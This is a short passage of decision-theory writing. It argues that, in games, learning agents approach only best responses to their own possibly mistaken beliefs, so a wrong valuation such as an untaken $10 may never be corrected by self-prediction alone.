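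The corresponding result for games allows for such errors because it guarantees only that the agents approach a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. They approach an equilibrium based on the true relationships only under additional conditions. A simplicity prior may well lead an agent to value the untaken $10 correctly from the start, but if it doesn't, accurate self-prediction alone won't reveal the mistake.
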